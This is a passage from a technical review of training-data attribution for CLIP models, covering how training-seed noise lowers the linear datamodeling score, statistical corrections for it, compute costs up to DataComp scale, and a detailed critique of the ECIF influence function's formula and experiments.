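
Researchers kept extending the LDS to new kinds of model in 2026. *RL-IF* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, with 100 subsets of 4,096 samples and three seeds. Work on text-to-image generators also uses the LDS, but usually with CLIP as a measuring tool. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), for example, the model under study is the image generator, and cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings is one of the baseline attribution methods.

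Part of the reason may be the amount of computation required. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) rejects the LDS for text-to-image models because the score needs dozens of models, and each takes about 8 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) of training on MS COCO to produce even minimally meaningful pictures. This argument hardly applies to CLIP on the same dataset, where a small model probably needs hours of training rather than days.

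Its other argument is that measurements on random subsets never show the effect of a whole concept. In a collection of celebrity portraits, more than half of the pictures may share an attribute, so removing half of the data still leaves plenty of examples of it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) raises a related worry, that a linear response per example can understate the relevance of the samples that carry a concept, but accepts the LDS for questions about a single number, which for CLIP could be the similarity of one pair or the zero-shot margin of one image. The LDS is much less suited to a question like "where did the model learn about dogs?"

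### How training noise lowers the score

Vary and colleagues analyse why a measured LDS differs from its ideal value. In their experiments on small image classifiers, the largest problem was training noise. Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, which lowers the correlation even if the attribution scores are perfect.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Write the output of one run as

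$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where F(S) is the average over all possible seeds and ε is the deviation caused by this particular seed. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of F across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of ε. Averaging R independent runs leaves F unchanged and divides the noise variance by R, so the averaged output has variance $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$.

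Now let G(S) be the summed attribution scores for the subset. The noise has mean zero for every subset and does not depend on the scores, so it adds nothing to the covariance between G and the averaged output. Only the denominator of the correlation grows:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

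The ρ on the right is the correlation without training noise, and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio. The factor $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ is also the best score that a perfect method could reach with R seeds. (The derivation holds for the ordinary Pearson correlation. Rank correlations shrink in nearly the same way if predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed.)

The table gives this ceiling for the median λ that Vary and colleagues measured in each of their main experiments.

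| Model and data | λ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on QNLI, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For a single run on CIFAR-10, seeds account for 77% (3.43/4.43) of the variance in the output, and the choice of training images accounts for the other 23%. This seed noise lowers the score. Adding more subsets makes the estimate of the lowered score more precise but doesn't correct it.

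Published scores are therefore easy to misread. Park and colleagues report a TRAK score of 0.355 on CIFAR-10, which would be about 0.46 without training noise, assuming five seeds and the same λ. Scores from papers that use different numbers of seeds are not comparable. A method whose noise-free correlation is 0.50 would score 0.39 with five seeds and 0.46 with twenty.

Comparing two methods on the same set of retrained models is safer. For any one query, the noise shrinks both scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which method is better on average. An experimenter could use uncorrected scores to find out whether TRAK beats CLIP similarity across the whole ranking. The correction matters for judging how close either method comes to a perfect prediction.

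### Recovering the score from two seeds

The correction that Vary and colleagues apply goes back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise, because they share the same data and any difference between them comes from the seed. The procedure computes the variance between seeds within each subset, averages it over all subsets to get $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and subtracts the noise from the variance of the subset averages:

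$$\hat\sigma_F^2=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar f)-\frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

It then divides the covariance by the corrected standard deviation.

In an invented case with two seeds, the variance within subsets is 0.0012, the variance of the two-seed averages is 0.0010 and the raw correlation is 0.30. The signal variance is 0.0010 − 0.0012/2 = 0.0004, so λ is 0.0012/0.0004 = 3. The corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(0.0010/0.0004) = 0.47. Vary and colleagues convert this to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2), which holds for normally distributed pairs and gives 0.46 here. In 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, the average difference from the normal prediction stayed below 0.006.

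The correction also makes the bound on the error fall faster as the number of runs grows. Without it, an experimenter must divide the runs between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce the sampling error. Even with the best division, the bound falls as the inverse cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, it falls as the inverse square root, so halving it takes four times as many. On the three tasks in the table, Vary and colleagues reproduced the ordinary five-seed score from two seeds with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs.

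The subtraction is unreliable when λ is large. In the invented case with 32 subsets and normally distributed outputs, the estimated signal variance would be zero or negative by chance for about 8% of queries, and the basic procedure would give those queries a score of zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues instead set a minimum for this estimate of a quarter of the observed variance, which leaves some of the bias in place when λ/R exceeds 3. A two-seed estimate for one CLIP query would mean little, but an average or median over many queries would be more stable.

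### Too few subsets, and noise in the scores themselves

With few subsets, the ordinary Spearman formula is biased even if there is no training noise. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho_M]=\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\tau}{M+1},$$

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of subset pairs that the scores put in the right order minus the share that they put in the wrong order. For weak correlations between normally distributed quantities, τ is about two thirds of ρ, and the formula then understates ρ by a fraction of about 1/(M + 1). The loss is 20% for four subsets, 3% for 32 and 1% for 100.

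Averaging over thousands of queries removes much of the random error but none of this bias. Vary and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimator that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho^{\,\mathrm{unb}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_M-3\hat\tau_M}{M-2}.$$

Suppose the scores rank four subsets correctly except for one swap of neighbours. Then $\hat\rho_M$ is 0.8, $\hat\tau_M$ is 0.67, and the estimator gives exactly 1. That is too high for this one ranking, but the estimator is only guaranteed to be right on average over many draws.

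On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this estimator matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with the ordinary formula, and as few as four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. Both results compare the average over 2,000 queries with its value on 300 subsets. They also used outputs averaged over 40 seeds per subset, so the 32 subsets required 1,280 trained models. The savings in subsets and seeds come from different experiments, so multiplying them would be wrong. Vary and colleagues did test both corrections together with two seeds, using several numbers of subsets, including 25 and 50, and the error kept falling as the budget grew. They did not test any CLIP models.

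Attribution scores are also noisy, because most methods compute them from particular trained models. If c is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the noise-free prediction, averaging the scores from E models gives a correlation proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$. An experimenter can estimate c from a few models and forecast how much a larger ensemble would raise the correlation. On the three tasks, forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured values, except for the noisiest version of TRAK, which needed five.

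Unlike noise in the retrained models, this noise makes the scores themselves worse. If a user can compute scores from only one model, the lower LDS correctly describes the quality of those scores. The forecast helps the user decide whether to use more models. For CLIP on MS COCO, Park and colleagues computed TRAK's scores from 100 models, and a forecast could have shown whether 20 would have worked nearly as well.

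### What λ might be for CLIP

No published estimate of λ for a CLIP model seems to exist, and values from other models are a weak guide. The CIFAR-10 classifiers start from random weights, while the language models start from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, which may explain their much lower λ. A CLIP model trained from scratch on MS COCO also starts from random weights, and the random choice of negatives adds a source of noise that the classifiers lack. Both facts suggest that its λ is not small, but they aren't enough to estimate it.

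Training CLIP several times on the full dataset and measuring the spread in zero-shot accuracy or retrieval recall would give only the numerator of λ. The denominator is the variation between models trained on different random subsets, after averaging over seeds, so estimating it requires retraining on subsets.

A stable overall accuracy also does not imply stable outputs for single queries. Suppose that on 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each new model is right with a probability of one half, independently for each image. The accuracy then has a standard deviation of √2,500/50,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The benchmark would look highly reproducible even though a fifth of its images gave random results. In practice, changing the seed probably shifts the results on many images together, which makes the spread in accuracy larger. The same reasoning applies to recall over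 a few thousand captions. An experimenter would have to estimate λ separately for the similarity of single pairs, for zero-shot margins and for each aggregate measure.

Subset size also matters. If the effects of the pairs are additive, the variance across random subsets that contain a fraction α of the data is proportional to α(1 − α). This is largest at one half, which is a good reason for the usual protocol of training on halves. With subsets that omit only 1% of the data, the variance is about 25 times smaller. If seed noise stays the same, λ rises from 3.43 to 87, and it would take about 126 seeds per subset to reach the ceiling of 0.77 that five seeds give with halves.

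A simple pilot for CLIP could train two models with independent seeds on each of 32 random halves of MS COCO, then compute validation-set embeddings with all 64 models. The median λ over a few thousand validation pairs would show whether two seeds are enough. Because all queries share the same 64 runs, their errors are correlated, so 5,000 queries provide far less information than 5,000 independent ones would. Repeating the calculation on random groups of the subsets would show how reliable the median is.

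The experimenter could also reuse the same seeds for every subset, as Vary and colleagues did for GPT-2. Any shift that a seed causes equally in all subsets then doesn't affect the correlation. This would probably remove less of the seed noise for CLIP trained from scratch, because the batches would still differ between subsets.

An aggregate output such as ImageNet accuracy gives only one number per model, so there are no other queries to average over. The standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.18 with 32 subsets and about 0.10 with 100. An LDS for overall accuracy would therefore need more subsets than an LDS averaged over single pairs.

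### Averaging over seeds or holding one seed fixed

Seed noise disappears if the experimenter fixes every random choice in training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this and calls the result single-model attribution. It predicts how one specific model would have behaved if its training run had lacked certain data, whereas standard attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without that data.

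The right version depends on the use. Someone who wants to know why a released CLIP model matches a photograph with the wrong caption needs the effect in that model, including the chance effects of its training run. Someone deciding whether to leave a website out of the next training set has no particular seed in mind and needs the average effect over seeds. A perfect single-model method could answer both questions, because its predictions can be averaged over many seeds, but the average effect alone does not reveal the effect in any one run.

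MAGIC computes the derivative of an output with respect to each training example's weight by working backwards through the recorded training run. With random removals of 1% of the data, it reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell as the removed share grew to 20%, as expected for a method that extrapolates from a derivative.

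Those results do not carry over directly to CLIP. In MAGIC's formula, giving a CLIP pair a weight of zero would remove only its own loss. The pair would still serve as a negative for others in its batch unless the weight also multiplied its terms in the softmax denominators, both in the derivative and in the retrained models. That change would shrink the batches. Removing 1% of the data would take about 6 pairs out of an average batch of 600, which hardly matters, but removing half would take out 300.

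The training run must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom note that researchers have found suitable variants of CLIP training, but finding one can take work. Evidence from language models suggests that long runs are a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that scores for a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model had an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22, even after a fix for exploding gradients. In 100-step windows on a larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. The CLIP models in the MS COCO removal test trained for about 15,000 steps.

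High learning rates cause a similar problem. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also traced effects through one recorded run, but removed each example from only one update. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.09 at 0.001, also the starting rate for the CLIP models on MS COCO. This suggests a risk for CLIP, but the two kinds of model are very different, so these figures don't predict the correlation for CLIP. In their experiments, rounding and hardware caused relatively little randomness once the seed was fixed.

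A fixed seed reduces the compute needed for the evaluation, since each subset needs only one run, but increases the compute needed for the scores. For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training one model, so scoring 2,000 validation pairs would take as long as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. Estimating average effects would require repeating this for several seeds. An aggregate query, such as the mean similarity of all validation pairs, needs only one backward pass.

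*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for many separate queries. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so the method measures a few informative combinations and estimates each query's scores from them. The paper tests this on a ResNet-9 and a 92-million-parameter language model. The method should save the most compute when many queries depend on the same training examples, which is plausible for the bathrooms and street scenes in MS COCO.

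### Cost from MS COCO to DataComp

The usual protocol trains 500 models, each on half of the data. If each model trains for the usual number of epochs, the total compute equals that of 250 runs on the full dataset. If each model instead sees as many samples as a full run, the total equals 500 full runs. The smaller design, with 32 subsets and two seeds per subset, takes 64 runs, equivalent to 32 full runs at the usual number of epochs.

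OpenAI's figures for the original CLIP models allow a rough conversion from training samples to GPU-hours. The largest convolutional model took about 256,000 GPU-hours for 12.8 billion samples. It used about 64 times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, the image encoder in the MS COCO removal test. Dividing by 64 gives about 4,000 GPU-hours for the same number of samples, or 3.2 million samples per GPU-hour. A small model would train more slowly than this, because the time spent on the text encoder and on loading images would not fall by the same factor. Newer processors would offset some of the slowdown.

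The table lists CC3M, a set of about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, and LAION-400M, which has 400 million, with an assumed 32 epochs of training on each. DataComp is a benchmark in which participants filter a common pool of web pairs and then train CLIP with a fixed procedure. The number of training steps is also fixed, so training on half of the pool takes as much compute as training on all of it. Training uses 12.8 million samples at the small scale, 128 million at the medium, 1.28 billion at the large and 12.8 billion at the largest, where the model is a large vision transformer. OpenAI trained a model of that type for 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. The other rows are for a model assumed to need about as much compute as a ResNet-50.

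| Dataset | Samples per full run | GPU-hours per full run | 100 subsets × 5 seeds | 32 subsets × 2 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, 100 epochs | about 9 million | 3 | 700 | 90 |
| CC3M, 32 epochs | 96 million | 30 | 7,500 | 960 |
| LAION-400M, 32 epochs | 12.8 billion | 4,000 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| DataComp, small | 12.8 million | 4 | 2,000 | 260 |
| DataComp, medium | 128 million | 40 | 20,000 | 2,600 |
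| DataComp, largest | 12.8 billion | 74,000 | 37 million | 4.7 million |

On MS COCO, the full protocol would take eight processors about four days. A university group could run it even if it needed three times as much compute, so there is little reason to use fewer subsets or seeds there. The full design would give a usable LDS for single queries as well as for the average, and others could check the smaller design for CLIP against it. For CC3M and DataComp's medium scale, the smaller design would reduce the compute to a level that many laboratories could consider.

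The table does not include the compute needed to produce the attribution scores. TRAK with 100 models, each trained on a random half of MS COCO, adds the equivalent of 50 full training runs, more than the 32 that the smaller evaluation needs. The corrections assume that the randomness in the scores is independent of the randomness in the retrained models, so the scores should come from separately trained models.

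At the scale of LAION, seed noise is an obstacle as well as cost. If the effect of each pair is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so is the variance between random halves. Going from 90,000 pairs to 400 million would then raise λ from 3 to about 13,000, unless seed noise fell too. With five seeds, even a perfect method would score about 0.02. This extrapolation is crude, and some outputs depend on a handful of near-identical pairs at any scale, which would keep their signal larger. For most outputs, though, two random halves of 400 million pairs are probably so alike that the choice of seed affects the output more than the choice of half.

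Sampling whole groups of pairs, for example by keeping or dropping everything from one website, would raise the signal if the pairs in a group mostly push the output in the same direction, because their effects would add up. *SurrogateSHAP* already sums TRAK scores by contributor for image generators. For CLIP, the resulting LDS would test whether summed scores predict the effect of a source, but not whether the individual scores rank the pairs within it correctly.

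## An influence function for contrastive loss checked against fine-tuning again

Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on a small dataset can take minutes, which makes retraining tests practical. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses such tests to check ECIF, the Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss. ECIF estimates how the model's weights would change if an image-text pair were removed from the training data, accounting for the pair's roles as both a positive and a negative example. Researchers can use the estimate to rank pairs, or they can add it to the weights and use the edited model instead of retraining.

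### The classical influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how much an estimate depends on one observation. Suppose training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise

$$\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)+\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss on example i and the last term discourages large weights. Now multiply the loss on example m by 1 + ε, so that ε = −1 deletes the example. For any ε, the gradient is zero at the minimum:

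$$\sum_i\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\delta\,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta)=0,\qquad H=\sum_i\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)+\delta I.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the derivative and following it in a straight line to ε = −1 gives the estimated effect of deletion:

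$$\hat\theta_{-m}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta).$$

The dot product of this change with the gradient of an output estimates the change in that output. (The January 2025 preprint prints a minus sign in the deletion formula, but the score it later uses to rank pairs has the right sign.)

The mean of a few numbers can be used to check the estimate's accuracy. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is also the θ that minimises the sum of ½(θ − z)². The Hessian is 4, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will move the mean by −6/4, to 2.5, but the true mean of the other three is 2. For a mean, the predicted change is too small by exactly the share of the data removed, which is a quarter here and would be a tenth for a 10% removal.

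The derivation needs a term in the sum that depends only on example m, so that this term can be multiplied by 1 + ε. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Neural networks meet these last two conditions only loosely.

The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since it has about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 150 million weights. The ECIF experiments make it much smaller by fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. At rank 2, this cuts the trainable parameters for a 768 × 768 weight matrix from 589,824 to 3,072. The preprint also uses LOGRA, which compresses the gradients by projecting the signals from the forward and backward passes separately. Another common shortcut is EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian by products of much smaller matrices. *Influence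 Estimation in Self-Supervised Learning* combines EK-FAC with a different, label-free definition of influence for encoders trained on unlabelled data.

### The derivative of the negative term

ECIF splits a pair's influence according to its two roles in the batch. For the positive part, pair n's own two loss terms, which the paper calls Pos, replace $\ell(z_m;\theta)$ in the classical formula.

The negative part requires a way to fade a pair out of the other pairs' terms. ECIF does this by adding log ζ to the similarities in row n and column n of the batch matrix, which multiplies their exponentials by ζ. At ζ = 1 nothing changes, and as ζ approaches 0 the negative disappears. For the image of another pair k, the loss becomes

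$$\ell_k(\zeta)=-S_{kk}+\log\Big(\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}+(\zeta-1)\,e^{S_{kn}}\Big),$$

where S stands for similarities already divided by the temperature. Its derivative at ζ = 1 is

$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\zeta}\Big|_{\zeta=1}=\frac{e^{S_{kn}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}}=p_{kn}.$$

This is the softmax probability that the model gives to the wrong caption n for image k. The caption-to-image loss gives the same kind of fraction, with the sum running over images. Adding both over all the other pairs in the batch gives

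$$\mathrm{Neg}_n=\sum_{k\neq n}\left(\frac{e^{S_{kn}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}}+\frac{e^{S_{nk}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{jk}}}\right).$$

The estimated weight change from deleting the pair in both roles is then $H^{-1}(\nabla\mathrm{Pos}_n+\nabla\mathrm{Neg}_n)$.

Extrapolating the derivative to ζ = 0 is an approximation, because the exact drop in image k's loss is −log(1 − p) rather than p. The two are nearly equal for easy negatives but differ more for hard ones. In the three-pair batch from the beginning of this report, removing the snow dog as a negative lowers the other terms by exactly 0.907. Its four softmax probabilities are 0.260, 0.073, 0.366 and 0.073, which sum to a Neg of 0.771, about 15% too low.

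The preprint, however, writes each fraction upside down, as $\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}/e^{S_{kn}}$. For the snow dog, the four reciprocals add up to 34.2. Subtracting them from the whole batch's loss of 1.997 would leave about −32, which is impossible because a sum of negative log probabilities can't be below zero.

The reciprocal also changes the gradient, which ECIF uses. The gradient of 1/p is −1/p² times the gradient of p, so each term pushes the weights in the opposite direction, and the easiest negatives count most. This factor is about −15 for the snow caption in the loss of the beach picture and about −190 in the loss of the bus picture. The preprint proposes a new influence function partly to correct the classical one's tendency to underestimate hard negatives, and the printed formula works against that goal.

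The printed expression is wrong as a derivative. The same error also appears in the preprint's algorithm and appendix proof, and a third-party Paper Notes summary of the conference version still gives the reciprocal. The conference slides describe the negative term without printing its formula. Only the code could settle whether the experiments used the wrong fraction, and the summary lists the code as "to be confirmed". The edited models kept their accuracy, which would be surprising if enormous, reversed gradients had dominated the edit, unless the regularisation greatly shrank the step.

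Two approximations remain even with the correct fraction. ECIF computes the negative term for a fixed division of the data into batches, whereas training normally reshuffles the pairs every epoch. A pair may look like a hard negative only because a similar pair landed in its batch. When researchers delete many pairs together, the sum of their individual scores includes the removed pairs' effects on each other, which the formula for a whole group leaves out.

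The preprint gives a theoretical bound on ECIF's error for a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. CLIP's loss is not strongly convex, and the bound would provide little reassurance even if it were. The bound includes the term G(1/a + 1/b), where G limits the total gradient of the removed pairs, a is the minimum curvature of the loss without those pairs and b is the minimum with them. Under the same assumptions, the original weights are at most G/a from the retrained ones, so leaving the model unedited has a tighter error bound than editing it with ECIF.

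### Accuracy after removing 10% of the data

The researchers ran the retraining check on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a vision transformer that divides each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA in a few-shot setting, which normally means a handful of labelled pictures per class. The three classification datasets were FGVC-Aircraft, with 10,000 pictures of aircraft; Food101, with 1,000 pictures for each of 101 dishes; and Flowers102, with 40 to 258 pictures for each of 102 kinds of flower.

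They removed 10% of the training samples in three ways: at random, by taking the samples ECIF rated most valuable, and by taking those it rated most harmful. After each removal, they fine-tuned the model from scratch on the remaining data and separately edited the existing model with ECIF. They repeated each removal three times with different seeds. The preprint reports these accuracies, in per cent:

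| Dataset | Removed 10% | Fine-tuned again | Edited with ECIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | Random | 23.07 ± 0.29 | 22.77 ± 0.09 |
| | "Valuable" | 22.93 ± 0.33 | 22.73 ± 0.09 |
| | "Harmful" | 23.50 ± 0.11 | 23.02 ± 0.07 |
| Food101 | Random | 84.93 ± 0.17 | 84.87 ± 0.24 |
| | "Valuable" | 84.80 ± 0.16 | 84.86 ± 0.05 |
| | "Harmful" | 84.83 ± 0.05 | 84.90 ± 0.01 |
| Flowers102 | Random | 68.16 ± 0.22 | 68.53 ± 0.12 |
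| | "Valuable" | 68.23 ± 0.33 | 68.26 ± 0.12 |
| | "Harmful" | 68.00 ± 0.16 | 68.30 ± 0.01 |

The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over the three runs. An appendix gives 66.67 ± 2.36 for a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Runs of 65%, 65% and 70% would give that mean and standard deviation.

If the scores are right, accuracy should be lowest after removing valuable data and highest after removing harmful data, with random removal in between. The fine-tuned models show this order only on FGVC-Aircraft. On Food101, removing harmful data gave lower accuracy than random removal, and on Flowers102 the order is reversed.

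Most of these differences are also too small to interpret. On Food101, removing "valuable" data lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points relative to random removal, or about one test picture in 770, and the standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.17. The largest gap in the table, 0.57 points between harmful and valuable removal on FGVC-Aircraft, is about 2.3 standard errors. With three runs on each side, a gap that large would happen by chance more than one time in ten.

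The preprint describes accuracy as "significantly lower" after removing valuable data than after removing random data, but the table does not support that for the fine-tuned models on any of the three datasets.

More runs would have been affordable. The conference slides put fine-tuning on Food101 at 875 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Detecting a true difference of 0.13 points with 80% probability would take roughly 37 runs per condition, so all three conditions would occupy one processor for a little over a day. (The preprint's time for the same task is 291.8, in seconds in the table and in minutes in the text. The slides' figure is exactly three times as large, while their figure for ECIF is exactly fifteen times the preprint's, so the claimed speed-up falls from tenfold to twofold.)

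### The unedited model as a control

The preprint's main argument for ECIF as an editing method is that edited and retrained models have similar accuracy. On Food101 after random removal, their accuracies differ by only 0.06 points. But when a removal barely changes accuracy, the original, unedited model will also be about as accurate as the retrained one.

For the table's six removals of valuable or harmful data, the edited models predict retrained accuracy no better than a guess that ignores which samples ECIF selected. Their accuracy differs from that of the retrained models by 0.19 points on average. The guess, which is the retrained accuracy after *random* removal on the same dataset, is off by 0.17 points on average.

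The preprint also compares edited and retrained models after removing 1% to 7% of the data, and the two usually differ by less than 1.5 points. That tolerance is too wide to be useful, because the graph for Flowers102 spans only about 1.2 points from bottom to top, and the one for DTD, a set of texture photographs, spans 0.8.

The natural control is the fine-tuned model before any edit. The Paper Notes summary includes a model fine-tuned without deletions, and its accuracy is lower than expected:

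| Dataset | No deletion | Random 10% removed, fine-tuned again | "Harmful" 10% removed, fine-tuned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 22.18 | 23.07 | 23.50 |
| Food101 | 83.85 | 84.93 | 84.83 |
| Flowers102 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.31 | 73.50 | 72.83 |

Taken at face value, this control favours ECIF. On Food101, the unedited model is 1.08 points below the retrained one, and the edit nearly closes the gap. But the control also implies that removing a random tenth of the data improves accuracy on all four datasets, and on three of them it helps more than removing the "harmful" tenth does.

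It is hard to see why random deletion would help so consistently. At the minimum of the loss, the positive gradients of all pairs nearly cancel, so those of a random tenth should add up to little more than noise. It seems more likely that the researchers trained or evaluated the control differently. A convincing control would be the same model that ECIF edits, scored just before the edit with the same seeds. It would also help to report the pretrained model's accuracy without fine-tuning, because if fine-tuning adds little, removing 10% of its data can't matter much.

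### Removal curves and rival methods

Larger removals provide better evidence that the ranking contains some information. On Food101, the researchers removed between 5% and 30% of the training data, starting with the samples ECIF rated most valuable. Accuracy after repeating the fine-tuning fell steadily from 84.7% to 84.1%.

The comparison with random removal is harder to interpret, because accuracy rose when the share removed at random reached 30%. The preprint takes this as a sign that Food101 contains substantial noise, but random deletion removes good and bad labels in proportion, so it does not make the remaining data cleaner. The rise may be variation between runs, in which case a fall of 0.6 points is not much larger than that variation.

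The preprint reports a gain of about one point on Food101 after removing the most harmful 10% and a decline after random removal, but its table shows random removal slightly ahead at 10%. The clearest result comes from ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with naturally occurring label errors, mostly between lookalikes such as wolves and coyotes. There, removing less than 40% of the data in ECIF's order gave an accuracy more than 10 points higher than removing the same amount at random.

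ECIF may succeed at this by recognising wrong labels, without accurately predicting each sample's effect. It is therefore important to compare it with a simpler score of how well a caption fits its picture. The researchers did this on Food101 with CLIPScore, which uses the similarity a fixed CLIP model assigns to the pair. ECIF was clearly better at choosing harmful data but only slightly better at choosing valuable data, which is some evidence that it provides information beyond plain similarity.

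Two other uses of ECIF involve no retraining. To test whether it finds mismatched pairs, the researchers mislabelled 10% to 30% of the samples in small image datasets, and the eight samples that ECIF ranked as most suspect were all mislabelled. With 20% wrong labels, eight randomly chosen samples would all be mislabelled about three times in a million. To trace a wrong prediction back to the training data, the researchers limited how far the weights could move and looked for the samples that could change the loss most within that limit. The resulting score is always positive, so it can't distinguish a sample that caused the error from one that made it less likely. The evidence for the score is that the top-ranked pictures resemble the misclassified one in shape or texture.

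The appendix compares ECIF with TRAK, TracIn and IF-EKFAC, an influence function that uses EK-FAC for the Hessian. According to the preprint, the researchers removed the 10% of the data that each method rated least useful and then retrained the model. The summary of the conference version gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | ECIF | IF-EKFAC | TRAK | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 23.02 | 19.84 | 18.27 | 19.48 |
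| Food101 | 84.90 | 78.26 | 77.27 | 78.35 |
| Flowers102 | 68.30 | 60.74 | 59.21 | 60.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.00 | 61.67 | 58.67 | 59.00 |

These figures are difficult to reconcile with the other experiments, although they appear to favor ECIF decisively. On Food101, removing the 30% of samples that ECIF rated most valuable left accuracy at 84.1%. If removing only 10% by TRAK's ranking really lowered it to 77.27%, then TRAK found samples with far more influence than ECIF did. Its scores would just have the wrong sign, and reversing them would make TRAK the better method for finding valuable data.

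The ECIF column also exactly matches the accuracies of the models edited to remove harmful data, so it does not come from retraining. If the other methods' columns also come from edited models, their low accuracies may only mean that the edits damaged the model. Either way, the table does not show that TRAK or IF-EKFAC ranks pairs worse than ECIF. A fair comparison would fine-tune again on the data each method keeps, with the same seeds and a random control.

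### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining data

Each retrained model starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, so removing a fine-tuning sample measures only what that sample adds beyond pretraining. If the pretraining data contained thousands of similar aircraft pictures, deleting one from the fine-tuning set may change nothing, even though such pictures were essential to the model's ability to recognize aircraft.

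LoRA makes this limit stricter because it leaves the pretrained weights frozen. Researchers could still compute an ECIF score for a pretraining pair from its gradient on the small trainable matrices, but the score would estimate the effect of including that pair in fine-tuning. They could check that estimate by adding the pair to the fine-tuning data, but they still would not know how the model would have turned out if the pair had been left out of pretraining.

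Success in fine-tuning is also weak evidence that the approximation would work for pretraining. An influence function extrapolates from the finished weights, and models fine-tuned from one checkpoint probably stay much closer together than models trained from different random weights. Seed noise may also be lower, as it was for the fine-tuned language models that Vary and colleagues measured.

The negatives differ too. In its misalignment tests, the preprint used batches of 16, whereas OpenAI's pretraining used batches of 32,768. Classification data also has few distinct captions if each one only names the class. In a random batch of 16 from 101 equally common dishes, at least two pictures share a class about 71% of the time. The ordinary contrastive loss then treats each picture's caption as wrong for the other, even though the captions are identical. Scores for such negatives are weak evidence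 about web captions, which are far more varied.

Fine-tuning is still a good setting for comparing attribution methods under a contrastive loss. At 15 minutes per run, training the 500 models needed for a full linear datamodeling score would take about five days on one processor, or less if training on half of the data is faster. The score would test the whole ranking instead of two groups of 10%.

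It could also test ECIF's most distinctive claim, which the reported experiments do not isolate because deleting a sample removes both its positive and negative roles. Researchers could keep a group of pairs in the data but mask them out of the softmax denominators of all other pairs, then fine-tune again. Comparing the result with the predicted effect of Neg alone would show whether the negative term adds anything to the positive one. Running the prediction with both the correct fraction and the printed reciprocal would show how much the mistake matters.

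## Leaving pairs out to measure what CLIP memorises

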